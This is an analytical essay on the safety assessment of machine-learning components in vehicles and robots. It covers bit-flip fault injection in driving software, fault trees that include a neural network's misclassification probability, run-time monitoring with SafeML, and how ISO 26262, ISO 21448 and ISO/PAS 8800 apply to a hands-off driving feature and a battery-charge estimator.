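Traffic determines how much time there is. Jha and colleagues describe a car on a freeway at 33.5 m/s (75 mph) whose safety margin falls from 20 metres to 2 when another car moves into its lane. A false throttle command at that moment causes a collision. The chance that a flip does harm is therefore a product:

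P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(wrong command, given a wrong output) × P(too little margin, given a wrong command).

A chip maker can estimate only the first factor. The last factor depends on the operating domain, just as a detector's misses per hour depend on how many people come into view. The factors can also rise together. Fusion masks a camera fault only while another sensor detects the same object, so a failed radar or thick fog can make a normally harmless bit flip dangerous.

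Errors late in the chain are less likely to be absorbed. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran a driving system on NVIDIA Jetson computers, small boards made for robots and vehicles, connected to a simulated road. Bit flips in the control software did the most harm, followed by those in planning and then perception. Similarly, the critical faults found by Jha and colleagues most often involved the throttle value (24%) or the controller's input (18%). But perception usually needs far more memory and arithmetic than control, so it will receive more bit flips and could contribute more to the total risk even if each flip is less harmful.

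### Flips that stay in memory

Fresh data does not mask a fault in a stored weight. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. They flipped two bits in the weights of its neural network and left them flipped while the system drove in a simulator for up to a minute.

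To choose the bits, they ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path and took the top 100. They then tried flipping bits in those weights and kept the flips that most distorted the path in a dangerous direction. To choose when to flip them, they used STPA to list situations in which a command would be unsafe, such as accelerating while already too close to the car in front.

| Flipped bits | Moment | Runs with a forward collision | Runs with a side collision |
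|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen by search | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen by search | Chosen by rules | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing which bits to corrupt mattered far more than choosing when to corrupt them. Jha and colleagues found timing decisive, but their false values lasted for one frame, whereas a corrupted weight is still there when a vulnerable moment arrives.

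The zeros for random weights are less reassuring than they look, because in those runs Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits, and Li and colleagues had found sign flips nearly harmless. The search by Zhao and colleagues mostly chose exponent and sign bits, so a fairer comparison would have included random exponent flips.

The collision percentages come from a search for the worst of the more than 53 billion possible pairs of flipped bits in OpenPilot's network. That search suits an analysis of attackers who can choose which bits to flip. The percentages are not failure rates for accidental flips, because an analyst would also need to know how often such flips hit one of the worst pairs.

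Many computers use error-correcting memory, which repairs single bit flips and detects double ones. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because this memory cannot repair them. But a computer that detects a double flip can reload the weights or hand over control, so the results mainly apply to systems that lack such memory or detect errors but do not respond. OpenPilot also relies on a supervising driver, who would have had an average of 3.6 seconds between the flip and the hazard in the runs where the researchers chose which bits to flip and when.

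Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. Deliberately chosen bit flips still caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs, so the narrower number format had not solved the problem.

### Heat, misalignment and late messages

Some hardware problems delay computation without corrupting any bits. For example, a chip that gets too hot slows itself down to avoid damage. If images arrive every 100 milliseconds and this slowdown raises a network's processing time from 80 to 111 milliseconds per image, the network must either skip about one image in ten or fall further behind with each one.

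Yuan and Kurdahi give success rates for their driving system when camera images go missing:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Overtaking is affected most, probably because other vehicles' positions change quickly and the car has to time the manoeuvre. The figures may not apply directly to a hot chip, which might skip images at regular intervals, whereas a loose connector can lose several in a row.

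If the computer queues its images instead of skipping them, its information becomes stale. With a delay of half a second at 45 mph, the car is 10 metres further on than the image shows. Software that doesn't check the time stamps will treat old positions as current. Yuan and Kurdahi's system discards images that arrive too late, so the message is missing instead of stale.

A misaligned camera can deliver sharp images on time, but everything in them is in the wrong place. If a knock turns the camera sideways by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres to one side of her true position, which may be enough to make her seem outside the car's lane. A vertical tilt can distort distance estimates, because software with a single camera can judge distance from how far below the horizon an object meets the road. With the camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a tilt of half a degree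 can make a car at 50 metres seem 70 metres away. Averaging successive images doesn't remove the error because they all share it, but a comparison with radar or lidar could reveal it. Yuan and Kurdahi's equipment can simulate misaligned sensors, but they report results only for lost images and bit flips.

Weak brakes make all of these errors more dangerous. *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018) models an electronic braking system that delivers only 50% or 25% of the force the controller requests. Its method divides the car's possible speeds, positions and brake conditions into cells and estimates the probability of moving from one cell to another. It then works backwards from a collision with a stationary vehicle to find the most probable sequences leading to it.

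A simpler calculation shows how such faults combine. To stop in time, the car must detect an obstacle at a distance of at least

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

At 35 mph, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 22 metres to stop. If a hot chip doubles the delay and the brakes deliver half their force, it needs 44 metres. A detector that works reliably up to 50 metres is still good enough if the control software accounts for both faults and starts to brake at 44 metres. But if the camera also has the half-degree tilt, the software will estimate that the obstacle is 44 metres away when it is really at 35, and the car will hit it at about 18 mph. With the tilt alone, the car would start braking at just under 20 metres instead of 22 and hit the obstacle at about 13 mph. The other two faults make the collision worse because the software has to estimate a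 greater distance, where the same tilt causes an error of about 9 metres instead of 2.5.

### From the simulator to the road

The simulations leave out some kinds of harm. In Jha and colleagues' scenarios, no vehicle followed the car, so a false command for full braking could not cause a rear-end collision. Uber added the one-second pause that contributed to the Tempe accident because it considered needless braking dangerous. Jha and colleagues also ignored skidding and slopes.

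The artificial faults differ from real ones too. Jha and colleagues put bit flips directly into the results of instructions, which makes the chip look more vulnerable than it is because the circuits would have absorbed some of the underlying faults. Li and colleagues left out the control logic and main memory, which makes the chip look less vulnerable than it is. They extrapolated their raw flip rate from measurements on an older generation of chips, after correcting an error in the published data. Some of the later studies in their 2025 retrospective exposed real chips to particle beams, which is a better test of the flips but does not include any traffic.

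Yuan and Kurdahi run the software on real hardware, which captures delays and scheduling problems that a pure simulation can miss. But the camera images are artificial, and a detector that makes more mistakes on real streets is less able to tolerate a hardware fault. Their comparison starts at 1% lost images and includes no fault-free run, so some of the failures may not be caused by the faults.

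The main purpose of *FaultGene* is to have a language model write the test scenarios, which Yuan and Kurdahi estimate cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. With 10% of images lost, the success rate for overtaking was 62.3% in the generated tests and 54.6% in the hand-made ones. Overtaking was the most sensitive manoeuvre in both sets of tests, but a difference of nearly eight percentage points is too large to accept in a risk calculation.

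The rankings in these experiments seem more likely to hold on the road than the percentages. Exponent bits were the sensitive ones in both Li and colleagues' classifiers and OpenPilot, and errors close to the throttle and brakes were the most harmful in both Apollo and the Jetson system. Fleet operators could supply some of the missing data on rates. Memory with an error-correcting code can log each flip it repairs, and a driving computer can log each image it processes too late. Dividing those counts by hours of operation would replace two of the assumed rates with measured ones, although the effects of masking and traffic would still have to come from simulation.

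## An underwater vehicle with a neural network in its fault tree

An engineer can put a measured rate of memory errors directly into a fault tree. To add a neural network's mistakes, the engineer also needs a probability for them and has to decide what that probability means. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) works through this process for an underwater vehicle of the kind that inspects pipelines and power cables.

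The vehicle is a modified BlueROV2 with eight thrusters, tested only in simulation. It follows a planned route around a tank, recognises six objects such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and ends its mission in a docking cage. Its object detector is YOLOv3, a widely used neural network.

### From a wrong label to an unsafe distance

The team first listed the mission's requirements, which included finding every asset to be inspected, hitting nothing, keeping a minimum distance from each asset and docking safely. They then did a HAZOP on the data flowing between components. For the flow from object detection to path planning, they used the guideword "wrong value" and identified misclassification as a cause. The possible consequences were erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. The mitigations were acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on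 critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain.

A HAZOP entry can have several causes and several consequences, so it does not convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote out chains of events, each linking one cause to one consequence. A chain might start when the network mislabels a pipe. The path planner then sets a waypoint without allowing for the minimum distance from a pipe, the controller steers towards the waypoint, and the vehicle comes too close to the pipe. The analyst joins chains that have the same consequence under one top event, using AND and OR gates.

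Analysts can also work backwards through the tree, dividing a tolerable probability for the top event among the components. Dong and colleagues suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark. They warn that these data may be lacking, and they set no probability for the top event.

With invented numbers for a mission that passes six assets, the division might look like this:

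```
Vehicle comes too close to an asset      0.001 per mission
└─ OR
   ├─ Thrusters or controller fail       0.0004
   ├─ Position estimate is wrong         0.0001
   └─ AND                                0.0005
      ├─ Network mislabels an asset      0.01
      └─ Sonar check misses the error    0.05
```

If the two events under the AND gate are independent, the network can mislabel an asset on at most one mission in 100. Divided equally among six assets, that limit is about 0.0017 per asset, or one in 600. The developers must then find out whether the network meets this target.

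### Estimating the error rate cell by cell

Dong and colleagues define the network's failure probability as the chance that it misclassifies the next random input. For the underwater vehicle, they count only the image in which an object first comes into view as an input, so that they can treat the inputs as independent.

They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (share of inputs in the cell × error rate in the cell).

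The shares form the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The team finds the error rate in a cell by generating many slightly altered inputs within it and counting how many the network gets wrong.

Real cells are tiny, but three large ones are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers are invented:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
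| Asset in clear water | 0.70 | 0.0005 | 0.00035 |
| Asset in murky water | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Asset partly hidden by weed | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.00235 |

The network mislabels about one asset in 426, which is worse than the target of one in 600. An unweighted average of the three error rates would be 1.1%, nearly five times too high, because it counts the rare hidden assets as much as the common clear ones.

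Both the shares and the error rates are estimates, so the total is uncertain as well. Writing s for a cell's share, λ for its error rate and V for the variance of an estimate, Dong and colleagues add up the following for every cell:

λ² × V(s) + s² × V(λ) + V(λ) × V(s).

Suppose the standard deviations of the shares in the table are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, and those of the error rates are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.005. The total then has a standard deviation of about 0.0004. Adding 1.96 standard deviations gives a 97.5% upper confidence bound of about 0.0032, or one in 316. Just over half of the variance comes from not knowing how often the vehicle meets hidden assets. Better records of what vehicles encounter would reduce that part, but further tests of the network wouldn't.

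The engineers could use the fault tree to compare two improvements. Halving the error rate for hidden assets would bring the estimate down to 0.0016, just inside the target, but its upper bound would still exceed it. Halving the sonar's miss rate to 0.025 would instead double the network's allowance to one in 300, which the existing network would meet even at the upper bound.

### How far to trust the estimate

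The method rests on seven stated assumptions, which amount to these:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every input in a cell has the same correct label, and the dataset shows how small the cells must be | Later data may include different objects that look more alike than any seen so far |
| The dataset has the same mix of inputs as real use | Developers often collect similar numbers of each object, however common it is |
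| In cells without labelled data, the network does better than guessing | The network may be consistently wrong in some regions |
| Inputs are spread evenly within each cell | Natural changes, such as lighting, follow patterns of their own |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | They all depend on the same network and dataset |
| For images, the main uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The estimated shares may be badly wrong |

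The third assumption is the most worrying. When a cell contains no labelled data, the team takes the network's own majority answer as the correct label. If the network is wrong throughout that cell, the method records an error rate of zero.

This may have affected one of the published results. Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a network that classified points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%, although the network had misclassified 1.8% of its test points. They attribute the gap to the network's robustness to small changes. But if the test points had the same mix as the operational profile, the test error would also estimate the misclassification probability, and the two figures should roughly agree. Errors hidden in the unlabelled cells could plausibly explain at least part of the gap.

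The published upper bound of 0.4899% also looks wrong. It is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, but the variance printed beside it is 0.000004. That means a standard deviation of 0.002, which gives a bound of about 0.88% under the team's formula. The printed bound is correct only if the column labelled as variance actually contains standard deviations.

Nobody could test every cell for the vehicle's images, because each image has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. The team trained a second network to compress each image into eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They then tested a random sample of cells around real images and took a weighted average.

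On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network had a test error of 8.5% and an estimated misclassification probability of 31.5%. A second network, trained on deliberately disturbed images, had a higher test error (16.3%) but a lower estimate (9.7%), so the two measures give opposite rankings. The estimate is the better guide only if small pixel disturbances like those in the tests are common in use, and murky water changes an image far more than they do.

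A single probability can also hide an important change. Training on disturbed images made the underwater detector more robust too, and Dong and colleagues count this as an improvement. But its average precision for the docking cage, a score from 0 to 1 for finding an object without false detections, fell from 0.91 to 0.71. That could be a bad trade for a vehicle that must dock by itself. Dong and colleagues recommend counting only safety-related errors, which would help if analysts also kept a separate estimate for each critical object.

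### Hardware and labelling mistakes in one HAZOP

The HAZOP in that study is an extract from a larger one. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe the full method, which they call HILLS and apply to the same kind of vehicle. In a HAZOP, a node is the part of the system that the analysts are examining. HILLS has nodes on three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the network's internal structure. These are some of its entries:

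| Level | Node | Problem | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier | Erratic trajectory | Sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance |
| System | Data values in transmission | Loss of communication | Hardware breakdown | Hardware monitor |
| Development | Labelling | Low accuracy | People mislabel images | Check labels |
| Development | Localisation | Wrong position | Poor match between hardware and machine learning | Common clock for data and results |
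| Network | Feature extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Deeper network |

The localisation entry shows why a shared table is useful. The sensor and the network can each work correctly while the software pairs an old image with a new position. An analyst who examined only the sensor or only the network would have no reason to check their clocks.

Qi and colleagues call a problem on the two lower levels a latent hazard, because a wrong label in a training set can't damage anything until a vehicle acts on the network's output. They list missing sensor data and misclassification as possible causes of the same crash. They add guidewords for data, including "incomplete" and "perturbed" (altered by an attacker).

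Connecting the levels is harder. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guidewords, so that an analyst who finds "no localisation" on one level checks for "no action" on another. They admit that this works only when experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, but its numbers are illustrative. HILLS is therefore most useful for finding basic events for a fault tree. Each entry has a single cause, so an analyst still needs gates to represent a blurred lens and a weak detector causing harm together.

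### Updating the probability during operation

A probability estimated before a mission is an average over all expected conditions. During the mission, the vehicle's software could use what the sensors are receiving to revise it. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, propose a way to do this and demonstrate it on a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a run-time monitor called SafeML checks whether each image resembles the training data:

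1. The network assigns the sign to a class, such as a 60 km/h limit.
2. SafeML compares the image's colour values with those of training images from that class. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
3. It draws repeated random samples to estimate how often a distance at least this large would arise by chance.
4. If the answer is 1% or less, it flags the image as unlike the training data.
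5. A Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle in front and the quality of its sensors, and calculates the probabilities of six safety states.

The flag has a large effect on the result:

| Speed | SafeML flag | Fully safe | Critical failure of machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | No | 42.5% | 4.1% |
| Within the limit | Yes | 2.4% | 54.1% |
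| Above the limit | No | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Above the limit | Yes | 3.0% | 42.5% |

When critical failure is the most likely state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. Treating the network's failure as a separate event is an improvement on conventional designs, in which a misread sign could leave every other indicator normal.

The 54.1% depends on how the designers set up the Bayesian network and isn't a measured failure rate. SafeML reduces the distance to a yes or no, so when the speed is within the limit, every flagged case gets the same 54.1%, including one in which the neural network had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge false alarms and occasional misses, but report individual cases, not rates. Their formula also flags an image if any one of the three colours deviates, although one sentence in the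 paper requires all three to deviate, which would produce fewer flags.

Measured rates would turn the flag into a usable probability. Suppose the network misreads 1% of signs, and the monitor flags 80% of the misread signs and 5% of the others. After a flag, the probability of a misreading is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.14.

Without a flag it is about 0.002. Either number could replace the fixed 0.01 in a fault tree while the vehicle is driving. Even with these invented rates, which are fairly good, six in seven flags would be false alarms, so the vehicle needs a fallback it can use often without creating a new hazard.

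### Whether a network's failure can have a probability

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that fault trees and FMEA are unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts fail randomly at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, for example when a design mistake lets two parts of a program wrongly change the same variable at the same time. Khlaaf considers measuring software safety through random failures technically infeasible and unhelpful for finding such mistakes. The problem is worse for learned models, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

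As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out, engineers following ISO 26262 consider both random and systematic errors when they design hardware, but only systematic errors when they design software.

The usual reply is that the inputs arrive at random, even if the network treats each input the same way every time. Software engineers had this argument decades ago. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) includes a first-hand account of experts who believed that software fails deterministically, and of contractors who claimed that their software never failed. The answer then was that most programs have so many possible inputs that engineers can treat software failures as a random process.

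*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives conditions for treating ordinary software in this way. Failures must be rare and independent of each other. If many separate faults each cause an occasional failure, the combined failures behave approximately like those of a hardware part with a constant failure rate.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) applies the idea to learned components by forecasting how often their remaining faults will become active. It considers this reasonable because such components are likely to contain faults and good methods exist for estimating how often those faults matter. A fault tree can include the result and still show where it came from. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), one tree has separate basic events for random hardware failures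 and for a sign detector's malfunction, which the paper describes as insufficient performance rather than a random failure.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether the probability is meaningful. This probability is the long-run share of inputs that the network gets wrong, and an OR gate can add it to a thruster's failure probability if both refer to a single mission. Khlaaf's framework also needs likelihoods, since it ranks each hazard by probability and severity, but Khlaaf leaves how to determine those likelihoods to future research.

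The objection about design mistakes is stronger. An engineer can't work out what to repair from a rate of 0.00235. The cell estimates help a little by showing where errors are concentrated. In the invented example, hidden assets account for 5% of the inputs and 64% of the errors. But analysts still need HAZOP or STPA to find a missing requirement, such as a safe distance that nobody specified for a new kind of cable.

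### When the reply fails

The misclassification probability holds only for the mix of inputs used to calculate it, as with the delivery robot moved to an evening route. Suppose the underwater vehicle moves to a site where 40% of the assets are in clear water, 30% in murky water and 30% behind weed. With the same error rates, the misclassification probability rises from 0.00235 to 0.0098. With the original sonar, the probability that the vehicle comes too close to an asset on a mission would be about 0.0034, more than three times the target.

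This case is fairly easy to handle because an analyst can recalculate the total without testing the network again, provided the operator records which cells the new images fall into. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously and watching it for sudden changes.

Inputs unlike anything in the dataset are a harder problem, because no cell has a reliable error rate for them. Molloy and McDermid (2022) warn in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training, so the network's confidence score may not reveal that an input is unfamiliar. A monitor like SafeML might detect that the images have changed, but somebody would still have to label images from the new site to measure the new error rate.

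Inputs can also arrive in clusters. Weed tends to grow in patches, so the vehicle may encounter six hidden assets on one mission and none on another. Under the original mix, the average chance of at least one error among six assets is about 1.4%, and it rises to 17% on a mission where all six are hidden. A fault tree for such a mission needs the higher figure. The long-run average is still correct, but the errors are concentrated in a few missions, much as 12 of the 13 incidents in Waymo's first freeway recall happened on two days. An attacker who chooses the inputs is an extreme case, since every image may then be one of those the network is most likely to get wrong.

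Finally, the network can change. Molloy and McDermid note that over-the-air updates may alter a vehicle's behaviour overnight. After retraining, the record of what the vehicle encounters is still valid, but analysts have to measure every cell's error rate again.

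## Two car functions analysed under three ISO documents

An analyst could put the underwater vehicle's thruster failures and misclassifications in the same fault tree. Car engineers usually analyse such causes separately, because ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, divides them among three documents. Researchers have applied these documents to a hands-off driving feature and a battery-charge estimator, both of which contain a learned component.

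### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and AI components

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, but not the systems' "nominal performance", meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, 2018). A brake controller that freezes falls under the standard, whether the cause is a failed chip or a programming mistake.

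A detector that misses a pedestrian in glare has a functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448, rather than a malfunction in this sense. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) points out that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", and ISO 21448 is used to test that assumption. It covers weak performance, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It also covers assistance by a remote user, which would include the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

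*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk in both hazardous groups. Engineers can change the function to deal with a known hazardous scenario, but they have to find the unknown ones before they can do the same for them.

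ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It keeps them apart because they need different measures.

The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI components, whatever the cause of their errors. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and adapts the methods of the other two documents to each. It also sets out how to manage training data, guidance that Salay and colleagues had found lacking in the first edition of ISO 26262.

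ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves hazard analysis to the other two documents and applies where engineers can expect to assign safety requirements to an AI component. If neither of the other analyses produces a requirement for a component, engineers have no obvious reason to consult ISO/PAS 8800.

### From three ratings to a grade

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event in three ways. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability is how easily people can still avoid the harm.

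| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | Simple |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low | Normal |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium | Difficult or impossible |
| 4 | – | High | – |

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's grid of 36 combinations. The sum of the three class numbers determines every rating in the grid. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", which means that the carmaker's ordinary quality process is enough and the standard adds no safety requirement.

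Some kinds of unwanted braking or steering are ASIL D, for example, while the failure of both rear lights is ASIL A.

ISO 26262's definition of controllability assumes a driver. It refers to "the timely reactions of the driver", as quoted by Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. For driverless vehicles, they propose rating how reliably the vehicle can switch to a fallback in the time available. They would also compare the fallback that the designers claim with what the vehicle can achieve in a particular place, since a car cannot pull over onto a blocked shoulder. The car has a driver in both cases below, but the definition already fits hands-off driving poorly.

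### Hands-off driving on the wrong road

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm consider a feature that steers the car while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still supervise, and the feature is meant only for certain roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. A learned perception module detects whether the car is on such a road.

In the paper's scenario, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The module wrongly locates the car on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The software then calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

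They analysed this scenario twice:

| | Malfunction analysis (ISO 26262) | Insufficiency analysis (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S2 | S2 |
| Exposure | E2 | Not rated |
| Controllability | C2 | C2 |
| Result | QM | Assess the remaining risk |

The analysis then used a cause tree, which resembles a fault tree, to trace the collision to a latent learning problem, a defect that training leaves in the network and that only some conditions reveal. A training set with too few parallel roads could produce such a defect.

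They argue that a QM grade applies only to the first analysis. The second has no exposure rating, and it requires engineers to assess the residual risk whenever a hazard could injure someone and is not generally controllable. An engineer who takes QM to mean "not safety-relevant" will skip that assessment. The learned component then gets no safety requirement, so ISO/PAS 8800 is never applied either.

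I think this is right, because an analysis cannot show that the function is safe if it is based on that assumption. But the example supports the argument less well than it seems to.

For a hazard rated S2 and C2, the grade depends entirely on exposure:

| Exposure | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for S2/C2 | QM | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |

The three ratings add up to 6, one short of ASIL A, so raising any of them by one class would change the grade from QM to ASIL A. All three are open to challenge. Exposure could be higher, since some drivers use a road beside a motorway every day. The top event of the cause tree includes a collision with oncoming traffic, which could well be S3. C2 may be too low for a driver whose hands are off the wheel on a road that the car has just presented as suitable. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that drivers may not know which conditions the feature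 needs, yet their malfunction analysis sets no safety goal on the grounds that the driver is responsible for activating the feature in the right place.

A stricter malfunction analysis might therefore have flagged the module even without ISO 21448. But that would not have been enough, because ASIL A would require careful development of the module, which would not by itself enable it to recognise parallel roads.

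Abbaspour and colleagues also don't measure the risk in the example. They assume, "for the purposes of this discussion", that it exceeds the acceptance limit. The example shows why somebody should estimate the risk of a QM component, but not that the risk is too high. The problem is not limited to machine learning either. An outdated map could put the car on the wrong road just as easily, and a map error contributed to the Cruise accident.

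### Requirements that change the grade

Abbaspour and colleagues use the assumed excess to derive a requirement to check the car's location with diverse sensing methods, and then nine more detailed requirements for the learned module. They offer these as a proof of concept, and judging by the numbers, much work would remain.

One requirement is for at least 99% correct judgements, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. Another requires the module to calculate its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a judgement, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in ten hours, so the limit of one false judgement is far stricter. The 99% figure is also weak because a module that always reported "motorway" would meet it in a car that spends 99% of its time on motorways.

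At 100 km/h, one false judgement in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. The paper's example acceptance limit is one undesired event per million kilometres. The module would meet that limit only if at most one false judgement in 1,000 led to such an event. Whether it does depends on how often drivers notice the mistake, and the paper has no data on that.

The most important problem is that some requirements let the module slow the car. For example, if the estimated position drifts more than 3 metres from the map within 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. Slowing like this on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. The car could also slow often, since a separate requirement expects the module to cope with satellite positioning errors of 5 metres.

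The original malfunction analysis considered only unintended activation. Once the module can slow the car, engineers also have to consider unintended braking, some forms of which are rated ASIL C or D. The measure against the insufficiency has created a new malfunction hazard, and a second analysis would probably replace the QM grade with a higher one.

### A battery that seems emptier than it is

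*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. No sensor can measure this directly. Conventional software estimates it from the current flowing in and out, the battery's voltage at rest and a model of its chemistry. The network instead learns how charge relates to recent readings of voltage, current and temperature.

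The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. If the battery is full but the estimate is 80%, the car may keep charging it. Overcharging can overheat the battery and break down its electrolyte. In extreme cases, overcharging leads to thermal runaway, in which the battery's own reactions produce heat faster than the heat can escape. The worst hazard that Skoglund and colleagues identify is a battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment.

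They give no ASIL for this event. If an analyst rated the injuries S3, charging E4 and controllability C3, the total would be 10, or ASIL D. People usually leave a car while it charges, which might justify a lower grade, but QM seems very unlikely.

Skoglund and colleagues left out ISO 21448, because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras or lidar. ISO/PAS 8800 still applies. ISO gives a similar example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. They divided the work like this:

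| Element | Document | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| The whole battery function | ISO 26262 | Find the hazards and set safety requirements |
| Conventional software, including any that prepares the network's inputs | ISO 26262 | Meet the requirements allocated to it |
| Run-time monitor | ISO 26262 | Block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway |
| Neural network | ISO/PAS 8800 | Show that the training data are suitable and remain so, and that the network copes with faulty inputs |

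The monitor, or "safety cage", contains no AI and checks the network's estimate against voltage and temperature. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can develop it to a high integrity level and leave the more accurate estimation to the network. Skoglund and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to intervene for every type of network failure. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

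### Bits stuck at 0 or 1

Skoglund and colleagues tested the network by corrupting its inputs. They ran the network, which other researchers had trained, on data from a battery cell discharging at 25°C. Each reading was a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1. For each fault, they held one bit at 0 or 1 for the whole discharge and compared the network's estimates with those from intact data. They tested both values for bits 3 to 64 of each of the three inputs, for a total of 372 faults.

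Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. As in the driving experiments, exponent bits mattered most. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, but temperature had the least influence on the estimate. An FMEA that ranked sensor faults by the size of the error in the reading would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

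The number format explains much of the pattern:

| Intact reading | Fault | Corrupted reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Bit 12 stuck at 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | Bit 11 stuck at 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | Bit 11 stuck at 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Bit 3 stuck at 0 | Almost 0 |

Bit 11 of the voltage began to matter only when the charge fell below about 44%, because above that level the scaled voltage was over 0.5 and the bit was already 1 (second row).

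A one-line range check would detect the table's reading of 1.6, but not its readings of 0.2 and almost 0, which are within the permitted range. A voltage near the bottom of the scale is typical of an empty battery, so these undetected faults would probably make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous direction. The published results cannot confirm this, because neither error measure that Skoglund and colleagues used shows whether an estimate is too high or too low.

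The tests were also limited because the network had learned from only six discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while a battery charges. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results are still illustrative, since an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge carries over into the next charge. They compared corrupted estimates with the network's intact ones, so the results do not show how wrong the network is when its inputs are correct.

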